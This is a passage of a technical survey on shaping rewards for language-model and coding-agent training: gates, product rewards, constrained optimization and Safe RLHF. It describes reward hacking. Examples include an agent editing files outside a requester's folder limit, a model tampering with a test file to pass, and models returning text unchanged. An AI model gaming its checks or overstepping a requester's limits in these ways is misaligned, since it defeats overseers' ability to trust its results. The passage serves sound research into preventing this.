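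Here *n* is the number of texts in the group, *k* is the number that break a constraint, and *r*_max is the highest quality score among those *k*. The margin γ sets how far below the group's new average the violating texts' scores must fall. In the paper's example, three texts have quality scores totaling 19, and the only one that breaks a constraint scores 8. With a margin of 1, the penalty is 4, which lowers the violating text's score to 4 and the group's average to 5.

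The method amounts to additive weighting with a weight recalculated for each group. In the group of four attempts where the only success edited outside the limits, a fixed weight of 0.7 gave that success an advantage of +1.73. With a margin of 0.25, the recalculated penalty is 1.33, which changes its advantage to −1.73 and gives each failed attempt that kept the limits +0.58. The method needs only one compliant attempt per group, and a model that freely edits outside the limits produces at least one in 98% of groups of eight. Liao and colleagues discard any group in which every text breaks a constraint.

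The coding agent could still come to favour Stop, since an attempt that stops gets the same +0.58 as an honest failure. Unlike a writing score, which can separate an empty text from a good one, a pass-or-fail test gives the same result whether the agent stopped or nearly fixed the bug. Scoring the share of tests passed would help.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. WritingBench measures writing quality out of 10, while the other two tests measure instruction following.

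| Training | WritingBench | IFEval | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 83.36% | 74.78% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 82.77% | 83.94% |
| Equal-weight sum | 7.13 | 84.04% | 73.91% |
| RLMR without discarding groups | 7.34 | 87.14% | 77.83% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 86.65% | 79.04% |

RLMR beat the equal-weight sum on all three tests, even when no groups were discarded. Most of its lead in writing quality came from discarding groups, a step that also removes those whose scores are all very high or all very low. But a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored slightly lower on ComplexBench with RLMR (52.35%) than with the sum (53.91%).

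### Gates between one instruction and the next

Some instructions make sense only in relation to others. If a requester tells an agent to get approval, then deploy, then report, a deployment without approval shouldn't earn full credit for the second step. *LSRIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) builds such relations into the reward. It averages the scores of constraints that apply side by side. For instructions with an "if", it scores only the branch that applies. In a sequence, it multiplies each step's score by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, once for every earlier step that failed.

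With λ = 0.5, an agent that skips approval but deploys and reports earns (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 0.33, compared with 0.67 under a plain average. An agent that gets approval and deploys but forgets the report still earns 0.67, so the reward depends on which step went wrong. This rule is softer than a gate because the unapproved deployment still earns something. To remove that reward, a developer could set λ to zero or add a separate penalty.

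Ren and colleagues tested the parts of the method on a distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Training raised its IFEval score from 61.7 to 71.5. With plain averaging instead of the structured reward, the score rose only to 67.6, so the structured reward contributed about 4 of the 10 points. Removing only the discount for later steps gave a score of 68.7, and scoring both branches of conditional instructions gave 67.9. On AgentIF, a test of instructions for agents, the model's score fell from 47.2 to 46.7, although the other five models improved.

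*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria by stage of the task and rewards a stage only if the answer meets all of its criteria, so a model can't make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. The rewards for different stages are added together, so an answer that completes only some stages still earns part of the reward.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole group

A gate can also exclude a whole group of attempts from training. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) does this for tasks such as revising a paragraph of a scientific paper, where no program can check the answer. Its reward measures the probability the model assigns to a reference answer after its own reasoning. With this reward alone, the model sometimes learned to return the paragraph unchanged.

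To prevent this, a language model writes up to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request, and the program checks that the reference answer meets them. It then applies two tests to each group of 16 attempts:

- At least one attempt must meet each criterion, though it need not be the same attempt for all of them.
- Each of the four attempts with the highest rewards must meet at least 60% of the criteria.

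If the group fails either test, the program skips the update and tries the request again later. It rejected 19.6% of groups on paragraph revision and 10.4% on medical questions.

Using the criteria as a gate worked better than adding their score to the reward. Judges preferred the gated model's revisions to the untrained model's in 63.7% of comparisons, against 54.6% when the criteria score made up half the reward. On medical questions the figures were 57.6% and 52.1%. Adding the score also did not stop the model from returning paragraphs unchanged. The comparison may not isolate the effect of the gate, though. The paper describes the judgments as identical, but it says the added score used graded criteria written by GPT-5, while the gate uses yes-or-no criteria from a copy of the model before training.

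On paragraph revision, the trained model also met 81.4% of the criteria on new requests, up from 46.2% before training, even though meeting them never raised an individual attempt's reward. Some of this improvement may come from the main reward, since the comparison is with the untrained model.

The method is better at keeping worthless answers out of training than at enforcing a single firm limit. If the folder limit were the coding agent's only criterion, the second test would reject a group in which the only successful attempt made an edit outside the folder. Training would then neither reinforce nor penalize that edit. In an accepted group, an attempt with an outside edit that ranked below the top quarter could still earn a positive advantage, because the gate doesn't change individual rewards. If the folder limit were one of ten criteria, an attempt could break it and still meet the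 60% requirement.

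## Multiplying graded scores instead of using a cutoff

A gate treats an attempt just below its cutoff the same as one far below it. A product reward, *u*·*c*, has no cutoff, because both scores can take any value from 0 to 1. For the coding agent, *u* could be the share of tests that pass, and *c* could fall as violations become more serious.

With the reward *u*·*c*, raising *c* by 0.1 adds 0.09 if the task score *u* is 0.9 but only 0.02 if it is 0.2. Likewise, the gain from raising *u* is proportional to *c*. If either score is zero, the reward is zero regardless of the other. The table compares products with sums that give both scores a weight of 1.

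| Task score | Intent score | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.40 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The first two attempts have the same sum, but the balanced one has the higher product. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies such ties as the cause of the drift towards easy scores described earlier. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) notes that several good scores in a sum can hide one that is critically low. The Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, had a similar problem. It switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean so that its parts would no longer be perfect substitutes, according to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in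 the Human Development Index*.

The last two rows show that when the scores are multiplied, a high score on one can still partly make up for a lower score on the other. A full success with a mild violation earns more than an attempt with no violation that passes three quarters of the tests.

### What a mild violation costs

A violation that lowers *c* from 1 to 0.8 increases the reward if it raises the task score by more than 25%. An attempt that scores above 0.8 can't gain from it, since the task score can't exceed 1, but an attempt that scores 0.2 only has to exceed 0.25. If the reward were instead the task score plus 0.7*c*, the task score would have to rise by more than 0.14 from any starting point. The product therefore deters violations much less when the agent is stuck than when it is close to finishing.

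Giving partial credit for violations can also undo the effect of a gate. Suppose the tests still give 1 or 0, but an attempt that leaves the folder gets an intent score of 0.5 instead of 0. On ordinary tasks, Range freely then averages 0.25 + 0.55 × 0.5, or 0.525, and Stay inside averages 0.488. Range freely has the higher average whenever a violation scores more than about 0.43. On hard tasks, its average was already slightly higher under the gate, and it is now 0.175, compared with 0.039 for Stay inside.

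The developer therefore has to decide how steeply *c* should fall. *ScopeIF* (2026) uses exponential decay, exp(−*αv*), where *v* measures how badly an answer breaks a constraint. If *v* were the number of files edited outside the folder, an answer with one outside edit would score 0.61 at *α* = 0.5, which is too generous here. An *α* above 0.85 would bring that score below 0.43. *ScopeIF* also guards against answers that collect many partial scores without fully meeting any constraint. It gives separate credit for each constraint met and averages the graded scores only over the broken ones, so meeting one more constraint always brings a jump in reward.

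A product can also be too harsh, because one factor near zero brings the whole reward close to zero. For this reason, *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which scores the steps in a model's reasoning, keeps the penalty factor for each type of bad step above zero. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train agents to recover from broken tools. Their efficiency factor never falls below 0.3, however long the agent takes, but four identical tool calls reduce the repetition factor, and therefore the whole reward, to zero. A developer could likewise keep the factor for short comments above zero but let an edit outside the folder score zero.

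*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) interprets the product of scores as a probability. If each of two scores is the probability that an answer is good in one respect, and the judgments are independent, the product is the probability that it is good in both. For example, suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating a reference answer on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on the first property and 99% on the second. Adding the usual reward-model scores, which are log-odds, gives both answers the same total. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second.

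Wang and colleagues train on the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. This sum ranks individual answers in the same order as the product but affects training differently. Halving *c* always lowers the logarithmic reward by 0.69, but it halves the product, which is a very small drop on a poor attempt. The logarithm would therefore keep discouraging violations when the agent is stuck, although a developer would need to replace scores of zero with a small positive number. In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, a small PaLM 2 model improved more with the transformed rewards than with the raw sum, at every strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

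### Helpfulness times safety

OpenAI used a product reward in training GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Its earlier models learned either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. That approach struggles with dual-use requests, such as a question about igniting fireworks, where general advice may be harmless and detailed instructions may not be. Safe-completion training scores the answer itself on two scales from 0 to 1:

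- The safety score measures compliance with OpenAI's content policy. Full compliance earns 1, a severe or definite violation earns 0, and borderline or minor violations fall in between.
- The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked. It is also high if the answer helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

The reward is the product of the two. A clearly unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little.

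Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two models built like OpenAI's o4-mini that shared the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. They drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and sampled four answers to each. A reasoning model graded each answer as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on malicious prompts, where the model offered alternatives instead of flatly refusing. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, safety was unchanged and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

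Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. The share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

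OpenAI's shorter summary, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, reports that both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5 received this training. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than the refusal-trained o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the method.

Even the controlled comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, because the safe-completion model also learned from different examples before reinforcement learning, and Yuan and colleagues did not train a version that added the two scores. They did find that the safe-completion model's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful than the refusal-trained model's. A graded safety score would encourage this, because a milder violation gets a higher reward even if the answer is still unsafe.

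In this training, OpenAI's policy sets the limits, not the requester. Users often want what the policy forbids, so fulfilling their wishes counts towards helpfulness, and the safety score limits how far the model goes in doing so. With the coding agent, the user sets both the task and the limit. The formula could stay the same, but the judge would have to work out the limits from each request instead of applying one policy to every request.

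Credit for indirect help would be useful for the coding agent. Suppose an attempt that keeps the limit but doesn't finish earns 0.2 if it ends with an accurate account of what blocked the repair. A clean success still earns 1, and any violation earns 0. If every unfinished attempt that keeps the limit ends with such a report, the average rewards are:

| Credit for a report | Stay inside | Range freely | Stop | Stay inside, hard | Range freely, hard | Stop, hard |
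|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.475 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.570 | 0.280 | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.120 | 0.200 |

Staying inside the folder is now best on both kinds of task, and remains best for any credit between about 0.02 and 0.43. The agent has a reason to respect the limit even when it expects to fail, because it loses the credit if it leaves the folder. The judge would need to recognize false or empty reports; otherwise the agent could earn the credit without trying.

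### A length penalty that depends on the task score

The most detailed comparison of products and sums concerns answer length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the task reward by a factor *S* that shrinks as an answer grows longer:

$$\hat R = u \cdot S, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here *ℓ* is the length of the answer, *ℓ̄* is the average length in its group, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. With *α* = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. The method is called Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³).

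Their analysis compares how far each reward lies from the group's mean, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Writing μ for a group mean, the differences are:

$$\text{sum:}\quad (u-\mu_u) + w\,(S-\mu_S)$$

$$\text{product:}\quad u\,(S-\mu_S) + \mu_S\,(u-\mu_u) - \mathrm{Cov}(u,S)$$

The sum gives a difference in length the same weight *w* whether the answer is excellent or useless, while the product weights it in proportion to the task reward, so a failed answer gains nothing by being short. The covariance term is the same for every answer in the group.

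Li and colleagues conclude that multiplying the scores keeps length control weak while rewards are low and strengthens it as the model improves. This holds when many attempts score zero, but not when they all earn similar partial credit. If every task score in a group falls to a tenth of its value, the standard deviation of the products also falls to a tenth, so the advantages stay the same. Suppose four attempts each pass 20% of the tests, three with an intent score of 1 and one with 0.5. Their advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last, the same as if each had passed 90%. This is useful when the requester sets a limit, because violating it still counts fully on a hard task as long as the attempts earn some partial credit.

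In their experiments, adding the terms caused the easy-term collapse described earlier. At every weight they tested, answers quickly became shorter and the task reward suffered. When they multiplied the terms instead, the task reward kept improving. They also compared GR³ with other length controls on mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 800 training steps. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

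| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without length control | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Answers cut off at 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Answers cut off at 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Penalty on correct answers only, strength 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Penalty on correct answers only, strength 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
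| GR³ | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The fixed cutoffs hurt accuracy on AIME, where hard problems need long reasoning, while the penalty on correct answers hurt it on the easier MATH500. That penalty measures each answer's length relative to the spread of lengths in the group, so when the answers are nearly equal in length, a few extra tokens bring a large penalty. GR³ uses the average length instead, which doesn't shrink towards zero as the model's answers become more similar in length.

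This difference, rather than multiplication, explains GR³'s advantage over the penalty on correct answers. Li and colleagues themselves show that when the task reward is 1 or 0, multiplying it by *S* is the same as subtracting 1 − *S* from the reward for correct answers only. The two methods differ only when the task reward is graded.

They tested that case on chat, where a reward model gives each answer a continuous quality score. Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GR³ scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. They then replaced the product with a hard cutoff that applied the length penalty only to answers above a set quality score. Every cutoff they tried led to lower rewards for quality than ordinary GRPO and made answers shorter than the original model's.

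Li and colleagues attribute this failure to the jump at the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6 and the length penalty is 0.1. An answer with a quality score of 0.59 keeps its 0.59, but one with 0.61 drops to 0.51, so a small improvement lowers the reward. Multiplying both scores by 0.9 instead gives 0.53 and 0.55, which preserves their order. The penalty in their chat runs was far smaller, roughly 0.001 for an answer of average length. If the cutoff runs used the same penalty strength, the jump would matter mainly in groups with nearly tied quality scores, where GRPO's normalization enlarges small differences.

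Multiplying the scores removes the weight *w*, but the developer still has to tune *α*. Li and colleagues used 0.33 for mathematics and 0.00133 for chat. They chose the largest *α* at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always earns at least its group's average reward. In a sweep with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 34.9% at *α* = 1, 45.2% at 0.33 and 43.2% at 0.1. The steepness of *c* needs the same kind of tuning when the second score measures a violation.

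### From length to a requester's limits

Length is easier to handle than the folder limit because much of what the model cuts is repetition. GR³ often improved accuracy while shortening answers, but an agent that stops editing outside the folder loses some ways of succeeding. With a product, the length of a failed answer also doesn't affect the reward, which is reasonable. But a forbidden action in a failed attempt should still lower the reward, so it needs the separate penalty discussed under gates.

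A requester's limit also needs a fixed standard. GR³ compares each answer with the group's average length. If a developer scored violations that way, an agent that always edited five files outside the folder would look normal. The failure of hard cutoffs in the chat test doesn't transfer directly either, because crossing the cutoff there triggered a penalty, whereas crossing the cutoff in a gate on the limits never lowers the reward.

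Whether the two scores are multiplied or added may not matter much when they conflict little. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined scores for the quality and variety of a model's answers. Multiplying them gave a win rate of 55.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 53.2% for adding them after normalization. On ArenaHard, adding them did slightly better on creative writing (69.2% to 68.8%) and hard prompts (32.7% to 31.1%), but these differences were within the margin of error.

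*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to handling limits set by a requester. It multiplies a pass-or-fail test result by a second model's estimate of how likely an answer is to be a demonstration rather than the trained model's own output. In one task, the prompt told the model to fix buggy code without rewriting it from scratch. Training on the tests alone still produced rewrites. Training on the product raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as those made by human programmers. Adding the two scores worked about as well.

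The second task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model had to return a test file unchanged. The training program ran the model's solution against whatever test file it returned, so the model could pass by changing the file. Models trained on demonstrations and then on this test reward exploited it in more than 96% of attempts. Multiplying the two scores reduced that rate to 1% and raised the share of puzzles actually solved from 20% to 60%. Adding the scores worked less well because solutions that tampered with the file still earned the reward for passing the tests.

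Damani and colleagues gave both scores a weight of 1 in the sum. A tampered solution that the second model easily recognized would earn about 1, while an honest failure that it couldn't tell from a demonstration would earn about 0.5. A weight above 2 on the second score would have ranked the honest failure higher, but they did not test one. The second score also measures resemblance to the demonstrations, 10% of which contained tampering, rather than obedience to the instruction. A forbidden edit that looked like ordinary work would not lower this score, so enforcing the folder limit would still require checking directly which files the agent changed.

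## Setting a permitted violation rate and letting the penalty adjust

A fixed weight, a penalty per violation and the steepness of a graded intent score all affect how often the agent breaks the folder limit, but the developer can find the resulting rate only by training a model and measuring it. In constrained optimization, the developer sets a maximum rate first, such as 10% of attempts, and the training program adjusts the penalty to bring violations down to that level.

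### The ceiling and its multiplier

The mathematics predates language models. A Markov decision process describes an agent that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and collects a reward, where the next situation depends only on the current one and the action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second quantity, called the cost, and a limit on its average. *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) solved an early version for systems such as computer networks, where operators might want the best average performance while limiting how often the system crashes. Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which later papers cite as the standard reference, covers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, according to its publisher, Routledge.

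For the coding agent, let *S*(π) be the success rate of a policy π, *V*(π) its violation rate and *d* the ceiling. The problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; S(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\pi) \le d$$

The usual method folds the ceiling into a single expression, the Lagrangian, with a multiplier λ that cannot be negative:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) \;=\; S(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(V(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

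The training program then alternates between two updates:

1. It holds λ fixed and trains the agent on the reward *u* − λ(1 − *c*), which ranks strategies exactly as additive weighting does with *w* = λ.
2. It measures the violation rate over recent attempts and replaces λ with max(0, λ + η(*V* − *d*)), where η is a small step size.

Under a 10% ceiling, a measured violation rate of 30% raises the penalty λ by 0.2η, and a rate of 5% lowers it by 0.05η. Altman proved in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under suitable conditions, there is no duality gap, so finding the right penalty gives the same best value as solving the constrained problem directly.

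At the solution, λ is the number of successes the agent gives up for each violation it avoids. If the most successful policy already stays within the permitted violation rate, the agent gives up nothing, so λ is zero.

### A 10% ceiling on the folder limit

The table shows the best policy for the coding agent on ordinary tasks under different ceilings.

| Ceiling | Best mixture of strategies | Success | Multiplier |
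|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Stop always | 0% | 10 or more |
| 4% | Stay inside 80%, Stop 20% | 40% | 10 |
| 5% | Stay inside always | 50% | 0.545 to 10 |
| 10% | Stay inside 90.9%, Range freely 9.1% | 52.7% | 0.545 |
| 30% | Stay inside 54.5%, Range freely 45.5% | 63.6% | 0.545 |
| 70% | Range freely always | 80% | 0 |

Lowering the ceiling from 10% to 9% reduces success by 0.545 points. This multiplier is the same for every ceiling between 5% and 60%, and it equals the weight at which Stay inside and Range freely score equally under additive weighting. A ceiling also determines which mixture of the two to use, which that weight does not.

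Beutler and Ross proved that this structure is general. If some policy stays strictly below the ceiling, the best policy that meets the ceiling is either a fixed rule or a mixture of two fixed rules, with a biased coin deciding between them at each step. They strengthened this result in a note added in proof, showing that the agent needs to choose at random between two actions in at most one situation. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* extends the result to *K* ceilings, which require random choices in at most *K* situations.

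The table also shows that success changes much more when the ceiling is too low than when it is too high. If the developer sets the ceiling one point below the violation rate of Stay inside, the agent has to hand back a fifth of its tasks and success falls by 10 points. Setting it one point above raises success by about half a point.

Even that small gain is doubtful, since *S* also counts successes that break the limit. At the 10% ceiling, 45.5% of attempts succeed within the limit, compared with 47.5% for Stay inside alone. A developer who wants only successes within the limit can maximize *u*·*c* under the ceiling instead. On ordinary tasks the agent would then always stay inside, and the multiplier would be zero.

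### An average over many requesters

Suppose half of the requests are hard and the 10% ceiling applies to all requests together. Staying inside on both kinds of task gives a 5% violation rate on each. Ranging freely then adds 0.545 successes per extra violation on ordinary tasks and 0.473 on hard ones, so the agent succeeds most often by using its whole remaining allowance on ordinary tasks.

| Ceiling | Violations, ordinary | Violations, hard | Success, ordinary | Success, hard | Success overall |
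|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over all requests | 15% | 5% | 55.5% | 4.0% | 29.7% |
| 10% for each kind | 10% | 10% | 52.7% | 6.4% | 29.5% |

This trade raises overall success by 0.2 points, but people with ordinary tasks face violations at three times the rate of people with hard tasks and 1.5 times the stated ceiling. If Stay inside solved only 2% of hard tasks, the gap would be even wider, with the agent stopping on every hard task and breaking the limit in 20% of ordinary ones.

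*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) identifies a related flaw in limits on expected frequencies. The only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever situation the agent reaches. With an average limit, the right action in one situation can depend on how many violations the agent would have committed in situations that never arose. According to the paper, limits that apply to each actual run do not have this problem.

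Setting a separate ceiling and multiplier for each kind of request limits the violation rate for that kind, but not for each person. At a 10% violation rate, someone who submits 20 independent jobs has an 88% chance of at least one violation. To protect each person, a developer would need a ceiling for that person's jobs, but few people submit enough jobs for a training program to measure their individual violation rates.

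### Oscillation and delay

The multiplier can bring the average violation rate to the ceiling without ever producing a policy that has that rate. Suppose the ceiling is 10%, η is 0.1, and the agent switches at once to whichever strategy earns more on ordinary tasks, ranging freely (60% violations) or staying inside (5%). Starting from λ = 0, the agent ranges freely for 11 rounds while λ climbs to 0.55. It then stays inside for one round, which lowers λ to 0.545, just below the tie point of 0.5455, so it ranges freely again. From then on it repeats a cycle of one round at 60% violations and ten at 5%, which averages 10%.

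The violation rate averages exactly 10% over a full cycle, but no single round has that rate, so a developer who keeps the last model gets one of the two extremes. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, acknowledge that their own method has this weakness, because the theory guarantees that the averages of the policies and multipliers converge, not the final ones. They suggest ReLOAD, a method designed to make the last policy converge. A developer could also save several models from the cycle and choose one at random for each job, but that makes the agent's behaviour as unpredictable as any other mixture.

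Real models change gradually, which adds a delay. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained a simulated robot whose costs and multiplier rose and fell throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising until violations fall to the ceiling. By then the penalty is too high, and violations keep falling well below the ceiling before the multiplier drops enough to let them rise again.

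Stooke and colleagues borrow a remedy from control engineering, where a PID controller reacts to the accumulated error, the current error and its rate of change:

$$\lambda \;=\; \max\!\Bigl(0,\; K_I \sum (V-d) \;+\; K_P\,(V-d) \;+\; K_D\,\Delta V\Bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary multiplier. The second responds immediately to the current excess and damps the swings. The third responds to the latest change in the violation rate, Δ*V*, before the excess builds up. If η (now *K*_I) is 0.01 and the agent ranges freely throughout, the ordinary multiplier takes 110 rounds to pass 0.545. With *K*_P = 1, the second term adds 0.5 at once, and the total passes 0.545 after 10 rounds. In the robot example, the full controller damped the oscillations and sharply reduced violations. Stooke and colleagues warn that the third term can itself make training unstable.

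The accumulated term can also grow too large. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that it increases rapidly when the limit is very tight and the initial policy is relatively unsafe. The paper replaces the sum with a weighted average in which old errors count for less over time. This prevents the build-up, but keeping a constant positive penalty then requires the violation rate to stay above the ceiling. If *K*_I and *K*_P add up to 5, the rate must stay about 11 percentage points above the ceiling to hold λ at 0.545.

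Measurement noise also causes instability. If the true violation rate is 10%, the rate measured in a batch of 64 attempts has a standard error of 3.75 percentage points, so λ moves a good deal by chance. Averaging over several batches reduces the noise but lengthens the delay.

### Violations during training and impossible ceilings

A policy that ends at the permitted violation rate may have exceeded it for much of training. According to Stooke and colleagues, proofs that the method converges assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so the policy can commit violations for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect. These violations matter most when training itself can do damage, for example by wearing out a robot. A coding agent that practises on disposable copies of a repository does little harm by editing the wrong files, so its final violation rate matters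 more.

Several methods aim to keep every intermediate policy close to the ceiling. Stooke and colleagues review the main ones:

- Constrained Policy Optimization projects each update back towards the permitted region. This requires a slow search at each step, and in a comparison on simulated robots, simple multiplier methods did as well or better.
- Methods based on Lyapunov functions add similar projections and can also correct individual actions. They gave mixed gains over multipliers and are harder to implement and tune.
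- Barrier methods add a penalty that grows steeply near the ceiling. They usually need an initial policy that already meets it.

The multiplier also fails if no policy can meet the ceiling. If the coding agent could not stop, its lowest possible violation rate would be 5%. λ would then rise without end under a 3% ceiling, and the task reward would gradually lose all influence. Beutler and Ross show that even when the lowest achievable violation rate equals the ceiling, there may be no finite multiplier that works. Theorists therefore usually assume Slater's condition, which requires that some policy stay strictly below every ceiling. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) make this assumption in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

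Moskovitz and colleagues limit the weights by passing each multiplier through a function that returns a value between 0 and 1. With one constraint, the constraint gets that share of the update and the task gets the rest. A multiplier of 0.545 corresponds to shares of 35% and 65%. Bounding the shares keeps the updates to a manageable size, but the ratio between the shares can still become very large, so it doesn't help when the ceiling is impossible to meet. They also found that momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward, made the multipliers "sticky", so they stayed high too long after the model met a constraint.

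### From Safe RLHF to later methods

Two papers from October 2023 applied multipliers to training language models on human preferences. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people compare answers separately for helpfulness and harm. They fitted a reward model to the helpfulness judgments and a cost model to the harm judgments. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Annotators agreed more often on the separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

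Their original goal was for every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and constrained the average cost instead, with a ceiling of 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. They updated the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

*J*_C is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the ceiling, and α is a step size. This update keeps λ positive, but λ recovers slowly from low values. At λ = 0.1, the same excess moves λ only about a hundredth as far as at λ = 1.

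After three rounds, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. The multiplier accounts for only part of this improvement, because each round brought new preference data and researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from the second round on. Dai and colleagues' comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, is more informative. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 still gave smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4, but the researchers tested no weights between 2 and 5.

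Moskovitz and colleagues instead wanted to keep a model from raising its reward scores too far. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one score for word overlap with a reference reply and another for matching its intent. Raising either score improved the text only up to a point, after which other measures of quality fell. They set a threshold at that point for each score and trained the model to reach both while staying as close as possible to its original version. The two best methods of this kind beat fixed weights tuned over the same number of runs, and the better one remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. But thresholds 10% too high or too low worsened the results, and finding good ones took ten training runs. A variant that searched for the thresholds during training needed only one run.

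The better method used equality constraints, which push a score back down when it exceeds its target and so allow negative multipliers. Negative multipliers would be a mistake for the folder limit, because they would reward the agent for breaking it whenever violations fall below the permitted rate.

Later work keeps the basic formulation but changes the constraint or how it is enforced. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that also take images. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements the method of Moskovitz and colleagues with a learned reward model, as a baseline for a different approach.

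Safe RLHF limits the average cost, which has no lower bound, so very harmless answers can make up for harmful ones. For example, one harmful answer with a cost of +3 and two harmless ones at −6 average −3, which meets the ceiling. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and instead penalizes unsafe answers prompt by prompt. A cost of 0 or 1, like the one for the folder limit, partly avoids the problem because no attempt can score better than one that keeps the limit. But the cost is still averaged over requesters, so a low violation rate for some can offset a high one for others.

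*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, which can work if the penalty applies only to the excess over the ceiling. In the example, any such penalty above 0.545 makes the 10% mixture the best choice, but the developer still has to know that minimum.

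Two recent methods make the trade-off when the model is used rather than during training. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues train separate estimates of the task reward and the constraint, then combine them using λ when the agent chooses an action. In their illustration, one action scores 10 for the task and −5 for the constraint, and another scores 9 and −1. The agent chooses the second once λ exceeds 0.25, without retraining. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and makes the trade-off during text generation. An operator can therefore adjust the trade-off after training, but the violation rate then depends on the operator's setting as well as on training.

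### Why state a ceiling

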